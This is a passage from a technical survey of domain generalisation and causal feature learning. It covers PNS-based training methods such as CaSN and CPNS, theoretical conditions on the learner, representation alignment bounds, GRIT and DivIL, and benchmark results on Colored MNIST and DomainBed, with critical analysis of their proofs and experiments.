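- **The representation contains all the input's information about the label.** Given c, the label is independent of x. This is the case that Ahuja and colleagues call fully informative, although the appendix of Yang and colleagues also attaches the opposite name to it. The basic version of CaSN relies on this condition and needs no record of which environment a case came from.
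- **The representation has the same distribution in every environment.** CaSN(mmd) adds a penalty on differences between the environments' distributions of c. If the share of cats varies between environments, a representation that identifies cats cannot meet this condition.
- **The label has the same probability given the representation in every environment.** This is the definition of invariance used so far. CaSN(irm) adds the penalty from invariant risk minimisation.

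Neither penalty works as printed. The first adds up the distances between representations from different environments, which is zero only if every input has the same representation. If c is +1 or −1 with equal probability in two environments, their distributions are identical, but the average distance between their values of c is 1. The second penalty measures how the error rate changes when the classifier's output is scaled slightly. This scaling never changes the sign of the output, so the error rate stays the same and the penalty is always zero. A working version has to replace the error rate with a smooth loss, as Arjovsky and colleagues did.

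For the first condition, Yang and colleagues claim that minimising SF plus a KL penalty yields a representation that keeps all the label-relevant information in the input and nothing else. The proof treats SF as a measure of information, but SF is an error rate, and a feature can carry information about the label without changing the error rate. For example, if colour is right 70% of the time and shape 75%, adding colour to shape changes how certain the best prediction is but never the prediction itself. A representation of shape alone therefore minimises SF, and the KL penalty discourages adding colour, so the result omits relevant information and does not meet the condition.

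Meeting the condition would not always be desirable either. In the noisy coloured digits, a representation with all the information about the label must include colour. The basic version of CaSN pools the training environments, as ERM does, so it cannot detect that the relation between colour and label changes.

None of the three conditions guarantees exogeneity on its own. If grass is equally common in all training environments and has the same relation to dogs in each, it meets the second and third conditions without being exogenous. Yang and colleagues assume that the condition for each graph is enough to ensure exogeneity under that graph. They acknowledge that their framework does not yet cover graphs in which the label causes the features, as it does with the colour of the digits, or graphs in which a hidden factor influences both. They also acknowledge that the theory is limited to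 linear classifiers.

### Later uses of PNS in training

Later methods still compare c with c′ but change how they construct c′ or what they assume. Two of them combine several kinds of input, such as images and text. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Seeking the Necessary and Sufficient Causal Features in Multimodal Representation Learning*, separate the features that all kinds of input share from those specific to one kind. In their causal graph, exogeneity holds for the shared features but not for the specific ones, so they derive a different training term for the specific features. For the shared features, they add the product of two losses, one that is high when c gives the wrong label and one that is high when c′ gives the right label. Unlike CaSN's M, this product targets the cases that monotonicity excludes, in which both happen.

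Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Causal Complete Cause of Multi-Modal Representation Learning*, replace the second network with a gradient step that moves c in a direction intended to change the prediction. They also claim to estimate PNS without exogeneity or monotonicity by using an instrumental variable, which affects the label only through the causal features. But their formula is still an average difference between two probabilities, and Pearl's fair-coin example shows that such a difference cannot determine PNS without monotonicity. They also compute the instrument from the input, so they are assuming that it is independent of the misleading features.

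Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, raise a more basic objection to interventions on learned features. A network can mix the numbers in its representation in many ways without changing any prediction, so "changing the third number" has no fixed meaning unless that number represents the same property in every environment. Their method divides the representation into segments and replaces one segment at a time with values from other images. It scores each segment by its worst result across the training environments, keeps the few with the highest scores, and trains a new classifier on them.

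The method reached 87.4% accuracy on handwritten digits with four unseen alterations, compared with 73.0% for CaSN with the IRM penalty. However, the theorem behind the selection assumes that causal and spurious information already occupy separate segments. The scoring formula also includes an optional stability term that favours segments whose replacement leaves the prediction unchanged, the opposite of what necessity requires.

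*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also uses the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), applying it to the individual steps of a language model's written reasoning to keep only the steps that the answer requires.

Zhang and colleagues use PNS for class-incremental learning, in which a model learns new classes in stages without forgetting the old ones. Many such models freeze the features learned earlier and add new ones at each stage. If the early features rely on a few convenient cues, they may lack the details needed to distinguish similar classes that arrive later. These cues are sufficient but unnecessary for identifying the early classes, and they can fail when new classes arrive, just as such features can fail in new environments.

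Their method, CPNS, defines the intervention as a change to the input of a fixed classifier. Because the effect of such a change can be computed exactly, the method doesn't need to assume exogeneity, but the resulting PNS describes the classifier and not the world. CPNS also avoids the loophole in CaSN's distance constraint. It finds the competing class whose stored examples lie closest to c, then moves c towards them in three small steps while penalising large changes. In a test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, these contrasting features changed the prediction 85.8% of the time. Contrary cases were rare, at 2.3% for comparisons among the current classes and 4.5% for comparisons between old and new ones.

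Zhang and colleagues added CPNS, CaSN and the method of Wang and colleagues to the same base model, DER. The table shows accuracy after the last stage on CIFAR-100 and on CUB-200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| DER alone | 64.4% | 52.9% |
| With CaSN | 65.1% | 53.6% |
| With the method of Wang and colleagues | 65.2% | 53.2% |
| With CPNS | 66.5% | 56.9% |

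CaSN added less than one percentage point on either dataset. The larger gains from CPNS suggest that the choice of c′ matters, but CPNS also differs from CaSN by comparing old classes with new ones and by starting that comparison only after 100 rounds of training.

Zhang and colleagues also directly tested reliance on an unstable feature, the background of bird images. They placed 90% of each species' training images on one type of background (forest, grassland or water), then tested the same birds on matching and conflicting backgrounds. DER's accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points when the background conflicted, and by 5.7 points with CPNS added. CPNS thus reduced reliance on the background without eliminating it, even though its training objective does not penalize features that vary between environments.

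## Necessary and sufficient conditions on the learner

In Yang and colleagues' theory, a feature such as pointy ears is a necessary or a sufficient cause of the label. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two words for conditions on the learner. A necessary condition is one that a model must satisfy to predict well in unseen environments, and a sufficient condition guarantees that it does. Pointy ears are a necessary cause of the label "cat", but a model that records only ear shape violates a necessary condition on the learner, because it has lost the information that separates cats from foxes.

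Vuong and colleagues try to explain why domain generalisation methods do not consistently beat ordinary training (ERM). They argue that these methods pursue sufficient conditions, which they cannot fully meet with only a few training environments, and violate necessary conditions in the process.

### The two necessary conditions

In this data model, every input arises from causal factors, such as an animal's shape, and environmental factors, such as the background. The label depends only on the causal factors, and this dependence is the same in every environment. The goal is a model that is optimal in every possible environment, meaning that no other model has a lower average loss there.

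The first necessary condition is that the model is optimal in every training environment. This follows from the goal, since the training environments are among the possible ones.

The second is that the representation keeps all the invariant information in the input. Write g(X) for the representation, and g_c(X) for an exactly invariant one, which has the same value for all inputs with the same causal factors and loses nothing that those factors reveal about the label. The condition is

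I(g(X); g_c(X)) = I(X; g_c(X)).

The representation must reveal as much about the invariant features as the whole input does, but it may contain the background too.

Vuong and colleagues prove that a representation supports a classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if it meets this second condition. If the representation has lost no information, the classifier can recover the invariant features and predict from them. Otherwise, any classifier must rely on environmental factors for some inputs, so there can be an environment made up almost entirely of inputs that it gets wrong.

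The "only if" part holds only when g_c is the minimal invariant representation. An optimal classifier needs only the correct probability of each label, so its representation can omit other invariant details of the animal's shape.

The condition also has to hold across all environments, so training data cannot confirm it. If every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the background perfectly predicts the animal's shape, and a representation of the background alone would appear to satisfy the condition.

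The existence of a good classifier also doesn't mean that training will find it. The raw input always meets the second condition, since it retains all the information. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that recovering the invariant structure can be computationally hard even when the data determine it.

### Three sufficient additions

The first condition becomes sufficient if any one of the following also holds:

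- The representation is exactly invariant.
- The training environments together contain every combination of causal and environmental factors, such as cows and camels on both grass and sand.
- The model is also optimal on data altered by every transformation that preserves the invariant features, such as replacing the background.

Like the second addition, the third works because the transformations supply the missing combinations. All three additions assume that inputs that look identical have the same label probabilities, and that every value of the causal factors occurs somewhere in training. Ahuja and colleagues show why the second assumption matters by proving that if the invariant features can take new values, no algorithm can guarantee the best possible error in every environment, even for a linear classifier whose training classes are clearly separated.

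The theorem also assumes unlimited data. If one picture in a thousand shows a cow on sand, that combination counts as present, but a training set of 1,000 pictures has a 37% chance of containing no such picture.

These additions are hard to achieve or verify in practice. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) also treats extracting only the invariant features as a sufficient condition, but points out that the inputs alone do not reveal which features are invariant. Methods therefore use penalties that push a model towards one of the additions. Vuong and colleagues describe such a penalty as narrowing the set of models that are optimal in training. If 5 of 100 such models generalise, a penalty that excludes 50 of the others raises the chance of picking a good one from 5% to 10%, but a penalty that excludes those 5 reduces it to zero.

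Data augmentation can do this by destroying the invariant information. Changing the colours of a picture usually leaves the label intact, but not if the label is the state of a traffic light. A penalty on differences in error between environments can violate the first condition instead. In the earlier regression example, the stable predictor's error is twice as large in one training environment as in the other, so the penalty would discourage the learner from choosing it.

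### The alignment bound

Representation alignment is meant to achieve exact invariance by giving the representation the same distribution in every environment. This conflicts with accuracy when the label's frequency varies between environments.

Suppose 50% of the images in environment A and 80% in environment B show cats. If the representation has the same distribution in both, any classifier based on it predicts "cat" for the same share r of images in both. Each error changes the number of images predicted to be cats by at most one, so the error rate is at least |r − 0.5| in A and |0.8 − r| in B. These two bounds add up to at least 0.3 for any r. A classifier that predicts "cat" for 65% of images is wrong at least 15% of the time in each environment, and one that is perfect in A is wrong at least 30% of the time in B.

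*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this bound for predictions about two groups of people. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves an earlier version that uses a different measure of distance and gives a much weaker minimum here, about 0.04. Vuong and colleagues use the general form, in which the distance between the label distributions is at most the distance between the representation distributions plus the losses in the two environments. Only partially aligning the representations therefore lowers the minimum. If the share of "cat" predictions can differ by 0.1 between the environments, the minimum falls to 0.2.

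The bound matters only if a model could otherwise do better. If the labels are so noisy that the best possible error rate is 0.2 in each environment, the two rates add up to at least 0.4 with or without alignment. But if the images determine the label, a perfect model exists, and exact alignment rules it out.

Alignment can fail even when label frequencies are equal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the inputs in one environment are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5. In the other, they are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. A rule that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 positive is perfect in both. Adding 1 to the first group and subtracting 1 from the second aligns them exactly, but each point between 0 and 1 then has opposite labels in the two environments, so any classifier's error rates in the two environments add up to 1.

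Zhao and colleagues also trained an alignment method on collections of digits with different label frequencies. Accuracy on the new collection rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the training collection kept improving. The decline is consistent with the bound, but a mismatch like the one in their example could also have caused it.

A method may also fail even if it meets every necessary condition. *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* proves a lower bound on the number of training environments that any algorithm needs to achieve a small error in new ones, and attributes the poor results to having too few. This explanation is compatible with that of Vuong and colleagues.

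### Compression and ensembles

The information bottleneck compresses the representation. Among representations that predict well in training, it selects the one with the least information about the input. Vuong and colleagues argue that this favours simple features, such as texture or background, and discards more complex ones, such as shape, that would transfer better.

The formal result is that the smallest representation keeps all the invariant information if and only if one of the three sufficient additions holds. One of those additions is that the representation is exactly invariant, which makes the result less informative than it appears. The result does not establish when compression will produce such a representation.

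Compression works in the earlier example from Ahuja and colleagues, where one binary feature determines the label and a second, unstable feature usually agrees with it. Suppose the two agree 90% of the time in training and the first is present half the time. Recording both then takes 1.47 bits, and recording either one alone takes 1 bit. Only the first predicts the label without error on its own, so compression keeps only that feature.

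Ahuja and colleagues prove a more general version for linear classifiers, in which the unstable features may take new values after training. Vuong and colleagues cite this work for the claim that compression helps only when the training environments are sufficiently diverse. However, the theorem requires coverage only of the invariant features in the training data, and ERM and IRM both fail under the same conditions.

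Compression no longer helps if the two features always agree in training. Each then takes 1 bit and makes no errors, so nothing in the objective favours the stable one.

Compression can also favour the wrong feature. In another example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label records whether two binary features differ, but it is flipped at random in 25% of cases. A third feature matches the resulting label 90% of the time. The stable pair takes 2 bits and is right 75% of the time, while the unstable third feature takes only 1 bit, so both accuracy and compression favour the unstable feature. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine compression with IRM's penalty.

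The experimental evidence on compression is mixed. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) reports results in favour of it, while Vuong and colleagues found that accuracy on PACS fell as they increased the weight on the compression penalty. Under either account, too strong a penalty could remove useful information, so the drop in accuracy does not show that mild compression is harmful.

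Ensembles combine several models trained from different starting points or on different parts of the data. Vuong and colleagues suggest, without a proof, that one model may learn a cue that another misses, so that together they keep more of the invariant information. This intuition applies less directly to SWAD, which they count as an ensemble, because SWAD averages the weights of one network at different points in training and so ends with a single representation.

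Ensembles might also help because averaging cancels random errors. *SIFT* (2026), a study of detectors that check whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, attributes over 80% of the detectors' instability to random sampling and finds that averaging over training runs can provide a substantial part of the benefit of invariance training. Averaging could provide this benefit even if every model in the ensemble used the same features.

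### When no model is optimal everywhere

The data model of Vuong and colleagues makes the invariant features fully informative, so the same predictions are best in every environment.

The noisy coloured digits do not fit this model, because the best use of colour differs between environments. The first condition can also select the wrong model. If colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, following colour is the most accurate rule in both. A model that uses only shape then fails the condition, although it is far safer if the relation between colour and label may reverse.

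In a regression example from Kostin and colleagues, the optimal model also depends on the environment. Their best invariant model has a mean squared error of 0.5 however large the shift is, but a model with all four features has a lower error until the shift reaches about 1.2.

Diaz and colleagues assume the opposite, that the unstable features add information in every environment, so their ceiling result leads to different advice. Both papers warn against keeping only the invariant features. Diaz and colleagues want the classifier to use the other features as well. Vuong and colleagues worry that removing those features will accidentally remove invariant information too, although their ideal classifier still ignores them.

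### Alignment within groups

Vuong and colleagues propose subspace representation alignment to avoid the conflict between alignment and accuracy. The method groups inputs with the same predicted label distribution and aligns the environments only within each group. For example, images to which the model assigns a 70% probability of showing a cat form one group. If the predictions are correct, 70% of the images in that group show cats in every environment, so the label frequencies match and the alignment bound no longer implies any errors.

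Exact groups would be too numerous, so the working version uses prototypes, which are 16 reference points per class in the space of representations. Each input joins the group of its nearest prototype. A second network learns to predict the environment from the representation and the prototype, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail.

The supporting theorem removes the conflict only within the training environments. It does not show that the aligned representation keeps the invariant information or works in a new environment.

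*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) gives an example of how this can fail. The label is positive when a hidden stable feature c is at least zero. The model's inputs are x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where a depends on the environment. Within each class, values are spread evenly over the ranges in the table.

| Environment | a | c, negative class | c, positive class | x₁, negative class | x₁, positive class |
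|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 1 | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Second training | 2 | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| New | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

The rule "positive if x₁ is at least 1.5" makes no errors in training, and x₁ has the same distribution within each class in both training environments. In the new environment, the rule correctly classifies only a quarter of the positive cases, and its accuracy is 62.5% if the classes are equally common. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers c and gives perfect predictions everywhere, but its distribution within each class varies between the training environments, so alignment favours x₁.

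Mahajan and colleagues use this example against alignment within classes, but it applies equally to subspace alignment. Because the labels are certain, the groups with the same predicted label distribution are the classes. Dividing them further with prototypes does not help, because x₁ is spread over the same ranges in both training environments. The example also satisfies the assumptions of Vuong and colleagues, yet their method can violate the condition it is meant to protect, because a representation of x₁ alone loses the information needed to recover c.

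Alignment within classes is safer when the stable feature has the same distribution within each class in every environment. For other cases, Mahajan and colleagues propose matching inputs that share the same causal features, such as photographs of one object in different settings. Two inputs with the same c have the same x₁ − x₂ but different values of x₁, so matching them favours x₁ − x₂, the right representation. When the matches are unknown, their method has to infer them. On two image datasets with known matches, the true match was among the method's ten best candidates just over half the time.

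## Controlled experiments with constructed features

Theory predicts which features transfer under a given shift, but not which features a trained network uses. This is hard to find out from real photographs because nobody has a full list of their stable and unstable features. Many experiments therefore use constructed data. The experimenter decides which features determine the label and which only correlate with it, and can then measure how much a model relies on each.

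But the experimenter also chooses the shift, and that choice determines which kind of incomplete feature will fail. A constructed experiment can show how a method behaves under one kind of shift, but not how common that shift is.

### Planted complete and incomplete causes

Yang and colleagues built such a test for CaSN, their method for learning features with a high PNS. They generated 20,000 training samples and 500 for evaluation, and planted four kinds of information in each:

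- The complete feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals this feature, except for random flips in 15% of cases.
- The feature they call "sufficient" is 1 whenever the complete feature is 1, and also in 10% of the cases where the complete feature is 0.
- The feature they call "necessary" is 0 whenever the complete feature is 0, and also in 10% of the cases where the complete feature is 1.
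- The spurious feature consists of five numbers that mix the complete feature, with weight s, and random noise, with weight 1 − s. The experiment uses s = 0.1 and s = 0.7.

A nonlinear function then mixes all of this into the model's input. To see what the network learned, Yang and colleagues computed the distance correlation between its representation and each planted feature. This measure is 0 when two quantities are independent and can reach 1 when one determines the other.

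With s = 0.1, the representation had a distance correlation of 0.90 with the complete feature, 0.65 with the "sufficient" one, 0.67 with the "necessary" one and 0.13 with the spurious one. With s = 0.7, its distance correlation was 0.91 with the complete feature but rose to 0.37 with the spurious one. These runs used a large minimum distance (δ = 1.1) between the representation c and its contrasting value c′. The results were worse at δ = 0.1.

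Yang and colleagues also trained a reduced version without the minimum distance and without M, the term that measures how often c and c′ lead to the same prediction. Over five runs, it still captured the three causal features better than the spurious one, but it did not reliably prefer the complete feature to the "sufficient" one. The remaining objective is close to ordinary error minimisation, so the comparison with c′ seems to help. The complete feature is only slightly more accurate than the incomplete ones, predicting the label correctly in 85% of cases, compared with 81.5% for either incomplete feature.

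The distance correlations are hard to interpret because the planted features are correlated with one another. Each incomplete feature differs from the complete one in only 5% of cases, so a representation that encoded only the complete feature, and did so perfectly, would have a distance correlation of 0.90 with each incomplete feature. If its distance correlation with the complete feature were 0.90 instead, its correlations with the incomplete features would be about 0.81, or 0.74 on the squared version of the measure. The reported values of 0.65 and 0.67 are lower than both estimates, and the printed recipe does not account for the difference.

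A similar problem affects the spurious feature. The ordinary correlation between the complete feature and each of the five spurious numbers rises from 0.06 at s = 0.1 to 0.76 at s = 0.7, so the score for the spurious feature would rise even for a perfect representation of the complete feature. The rise to 0.37 is therefore not enough to support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that CaSN tends to pick up spurious information when there is more of it. A better test would change the spurious numbers while holding the complete feature fixed, and check whether the representation changes.

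All the data come from a single environment, so the experiment measures what CaSN learns but does not test whether any of the features transfer under distribution shift.

### Which planted feature is which

The names of the two incomplete features appear to be swapped. Of 1,000 cases, 500 have the complete feature. The "sufficient" feature is present in all of these and in 50 of the other 500. Of the 550 cases with it, 500 × 0.85 + 50 × 0.15 = 432.5 have the label, or 79%. The 450 cases without it also lack the complete feature, so 85% of them lack the label. By the same calculation, 85% of cases with the "necessary" feature have the label, and 79% of cases without it lack the label.

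The table adds PN, PS and PNS from the formulas that assume exogeneity and monotonicity.

| Planted feature | P(Y = 1 given feature) | P(Y = 0 given no feature) | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Called "sufficient" | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Called "necessary" | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

By Yang and colleagues' definition, the presence of the sufficient feature should indicate the label as reliably as the presence of the complete feature, and only its absence should be less informative. The recipe produces the opposite, including in the latest version of the paper. The error may be only in the text. But if the code follows the recipe, the reduced version of CaSN confused the complete feature with the necessary one, which corresponds to pointy ears rather than visible feet.

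The recipe also breaks two of the theory's assumptions. In the 15% of cases with a flipped label, the label is the opposite of the complete feature, so adding the feature would remove the label. These are contrary cases, which monotonicity rules out. The true PNS of the complete feature is therefore 0.85, the top of the range that the data allow, not 0.70. In addition, the label depends on the complete feature alone, so changing either incomplete feature by itself would not change the label. To handle this, Yang and colleagues treat a change in an incomplete feature as a change in the complete feature behind it.

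### Coloured digits

Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, does include a shift. Random label flips limit the accuracy of predicting the label from shape to 75% in every environment, while predicting it from colour is 90%, 80% and 10% accurate in the three usual environments.

Yang and colleagues trained on two of these environments and tested on the third. They took the results for the other methods from DomainBed, a 2020 benchmark suite that tunes all methods by the same rules. The table shows accuracy in the test environment for four of the nine methods. GroupDRO gives more weight to the environments where the model does worst.

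| Method | Colour right 90% in test | Colour right 80% in test | Colour right 10% in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.7% | 72.9% | 10.0% |
| IRM | 72.5% | 73.3% | 10.2% |
| GroupDRO | 73.1% | 73.2% | 10.0% |
| CaSN | 72.6% | 73.7% | 10.3% |

Only the last column tests whether a method can ignore colour when colour is the better signal in training. In the first two columns, the training data include the environment with reversed colours, so colour is right only 45% or 50% of the time across the training data, and a model trained the ordinary way can do better by using shape. In the last column, colour is right 85% of the time in training. Every method learned to follow it, and was right about 10% of the time when the colours were reversed in testing. CaSN's lead of 0.3 points over ERM is no larger than its standard error.

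The rule for choosing the training settings makes this outcome likely. DomainBed selects the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, where a model that follows colour scores 85% and one that follows shape scores 75%. *DivIL* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead reused the settings of the original IRM experiment, which keep the penalty low until the 190th pass through the data and then raise it sharply. With these settings, IRM reached 65.3% in the environment with reversed colours. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) found a related problem with its own method. Many saved versions of the model had an average loss of 0.35 to 0.42 in the training environments but only 0.22 to 0.30 in the one with reversed colours. Among versions with the same training loss, the loss with reversed colours varied widely, so training loss was a poor guide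 to which versions would transfer.

The two training environments are also very similar, since the reliability of colour differs between them by only ten percentage points. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* argues that the diversity of environments matters more than their number. In its linear model with Gaussian data, the number of samples needed from each environment is inversely proportional to the number of environments and to the square of γ, which measures how far the unstable features shift between environments. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the stable features. A large γ is not always enough, because the environments may differ strongly in one unstable feature and hardly at all in another.

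Results from 2025 are much better than those in the table, usually because the learner gets more information. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares methods by their worst-group accuracy, where a group is a combination of label and colour. GroupDRO and the resampling method use these groups in training, while ERM does not.

| Share of training digits where colour matches the label | ERM | GroupDRO | Resampling the groups |
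|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30.9% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| 90% | 7.8% | 72.7% | 70.8% |
| 95% | 10.1% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 99% | 8.5% | 38.7% | 45.4% |

A method that is given the group labels almost solves the problem when 5% of the digits break the pattern. When only 1% do, the rare groups have too few examples for even that method to learn from.

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) needs less information, because it does not require labels for when the colours changed in the training data. It trains a representation in which a detector of distribution shift finds no shift. Red and green versions of the same digit ended up at almost the same point in this representation, whereas under ERM the digits formed two clusters by colour. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies the design to text classification, with planted shortcuts whose strength varies between the training environments.

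### When a penalty suppresses stable features

A penalty that removes colour may also weaken the model's use of shape, which Wang and colleagues call over-invariance. They define an over-invariant feature as a part of the invariant information that predicts the label as well as all of it does in the training data, but not in the test data. For example, visible feet are such a feature when every cat in the training data shows its feet. A method designed to resolve the conflict between stable and unstable features may therefore worsen the other conflict, between incomplete causal features.

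Wang and colleagues looked for the effect using generated inputs with eight invariant and eight spurious numbers. The label is +1 or −1. Each invariant number is ten times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 5, 3, 1 or 0.1. The spurious numbers have the same form but follow a copy of the label whose sign is reversed in 30% of training cases and 70% of test cases. They trained small networks with two penalties, the IRM penalty and the VREx penalty, which penalises differences in error between environments. They measured the "strength" of each group of invariant numbers by setting all other inputs to zero and taking the length of the resulting representation.

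Strength varied considerably between the groups, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalties make a model neglect some invariant features. The experiment shows that models trained with the penalties neglect some of these features, but not that the penalties are the cause. The published strengths do not cover ordinary ERM, which may be just as selective. Neglecting some of the numbers also does not reduce accuracy here. A single invariant number with a standard deviation of 1 gives the right label practically every time, because its noise would have to exceed ten standard deviations to change the sign. The invariant numbers and the label have the same joint distribution in training and test, so any part of the invariant numbers that predicts as well as all of them in training must also do so in the test. Over-invariance, as Wang and colleagues define it, therefore cannot occur in these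 data.

Their results on the coloured digits are better evidence. They tested each model in the environment with reversed colours and on grey digits, where only shape is available. Fishr, a third method, matches the gradients of the loss between environments. The last two columns show the results after adding DivIL, the remedy Wang and colleagues propose.

| Method | Training | Reversed colours | Grey digits | Reversed colours, with DivIL | Grey digits, with DivIL |
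|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.5% | 14.2% | 70.7% | – | – |
| IRM | 71.5% | 65.3% | 66.7% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| VREx | 72.1% | 67.1% | 69.0% | 67.5% | 69.3% |
| Fishr | 71.3% | 69.2% | 70.4% | 69.3% | 70.4% |

ERM was the most accurate method on the grey digits. It had evidently learned to recognise shape, but its predictions followed colour instead whenever colour was present. The model trained with IRM's penalty was four points less accurate than ERM on these digits, so the penalty appears to have made it lose some stable information. The loss was smaller for VREx and negligible for Fishr. Each method was run only five times, and IRM's result has a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so even its four-point drop is uncertain.

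DivIL adds a contrastive loss to the invariance penalty. This loss trains the network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same input and different representations to different inputs, which encourages it to keep details that the penalty would otherwise suppress. DivIL also sets a random part of the representation to zero when making this comparison. On the coloured digits, the gains were 0.1 to 1.1 points, within the variation between runs.

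The gains were larger on Spurious-Motif, an artificial dataset of graphs. One part of each graph determines its class, and the rest is correlated with the class at a strength the experimenter sets. With a network that first picks out the relevant part of the graph, DivIL raised accuracy from 63.4% to 63.9% at the weakest correlation, from 65.5% to 70.0% at the middle one and from 59.6% to 66.9% at the strongest. These figures are also noisy, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. When a graph contained several invariant parts, the earlier methods usually focused on only one of them.

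### Removing only the unstable directions

*GRIT* tries to avoid this loss by identifying what to remove before training the classifier. It uses invariant pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in something irrelevant to the label, such as the same digit in red and in green. The method has four steps:

1. A fixed, pretrained network turns both members of each pair into lists of numbers.
2. The method subtracts one list from the other. The differences show how the features change when only the colour does.
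3. It finds the r directions in which these differences vary most, and removes them from the features of all the training data.
4. It trains an ordinary classifier on what remains.

The main alternative, prediction consistency, penalises the classifier for giving different scores to the members of a pair. Suppose the differences within pairs have a variance of 4 in the direction of colour and, because the pairs are imperfect, a variance of 1 in a direction that encodes shape. With r = 1, GRIT removes colour completely and leaves shape unchanged. The consistency penalty is λ(4w₁² + w₂²), where w₁ and w₂ are the classifier's weights on colour and shape, so a λ large enough to suppress colour also shrinks the weight on shape.

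GRIT's advantage depends on choosing r well. If r is too small, some unstable directions remain, and a classifier that uses them can misclassify almost every example in a sufficiently bad environment. If r is too large, GRIT also removes stable information. *GRIT* proves a bound on the loss in a new environment, with one term for directions removed unnecessarily and another for errors in the estimated directions. The second term depends on how strongly the pairs vary in the weakest unstable direction, relative to the noise, so even a thousand pairs that vary only the colour do not help identify an unstable background.

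The experiments used features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. With 256 pairs of coloured digits, accuracy under reversed colours rose from 17.0% for ERM to 57.2% with prediction consistency and 67.9% with GRIT. Combining GRIT with IRM's penalty gave the best result, 70.3%. On photographs of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, GRIT raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%. It added only two points to GroupDRO, which uses group labels and scored 79.8% without GRIT. Across both datasets and eight training objectives, GRIT beat prediction consistency in 15 of 16 comparisons. All methods were tuned on validation data that included other colour environments or group labels, more information than DomainBed's rule allows.

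Another experiment tests the theory more directly because the unstable directions are known exactly. It gives digits two colour cues that each match the label 95% of the time in training, and reverses that relationship in the test. The error in the estimated directions roughly halved each time the number of pairs quadrupled. Prediction consistency was competitive with GRIT when there were few pairs, but with 4,096 pairs it reached 71.4% accuracy and GRIT reached 80.0%.

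The UrbanCars dataset has two unstable features, the background and a nearby object, that are both correlated with the type of car. *GRIT* divides 256 pairs between those that change only the background and those that change only the object. The table gives accuracy when one of the two correlations reverses, and on the worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object.

| Pairs used by GRIT | Background reversed | Object reversed | Worst group |
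|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 45.4% | 76.0% | 20.4% |
| 256 background | 88.5% | 68.4% | 56.7% |
| 128 of each | 79.1% | 85.1% | 71.9% |
| 256 object | 53.9% | 94.1% | 43.8% |

Removing only the background lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 68.4% when the object was misleading, probably because the classifier then relied more on the object. Using both kinds of pair gave the best worst-group accuracy by 15 points, although the benefit was smaller when the validation data more closely resembled the training data.

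Whoever supplies the pairs has to know in advance which variation is irrelevant. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) shows why this matters, using two versions of the coloured digits. In the first, colour is only correlated with the label, while in the second it directly affects the label, by an amount that varies between environments. Pairs of red and green digits would lead GRIT to discard colour in both versions, which is a mistake in the second. The paper's method models the differences between environments instead of discarding whatever varies. In every test environment of both versions, it came closer to the best attainable accuracy than the methods it was compared with.

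## Benchmark comparisons on images, graphs and medical scans

Benchmarks of collected data have more realistic shifts than constructed experiments, but their main evidence is a model's accuracy in an unseen environment.

### The DomainBed protocol

Researchers used to test domain generalisation methods on different datasets, with different networks and different rules for choosing the training settings. Some papers did not explain how they chose the settings, so they may have used the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built DomainBed to compare methods on equal terms. It contains seven image datasets, including the coloured digits, PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and VLCS (four collections of photographs). The default procedure for each dataset has five steps:

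1. Hold out one environment for testing and train on the others.
2. For each method, draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of a penalty, and train a network with each.
3. Pick the network with the highest accuracy on a fifth of the data from the training environments, which the networks did not train on.
4. Measure its accuracy in the held-out environment. Do the same with every other environment held out, and average the results.
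5. Repeat everything three times with new random choices to estimate the standard error.

Ordinary training (ERM) averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets, while the eight other methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets; on PACS, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ERM did well because they used a larger network, stronger data augmentation and more careful tuning than earlier work.

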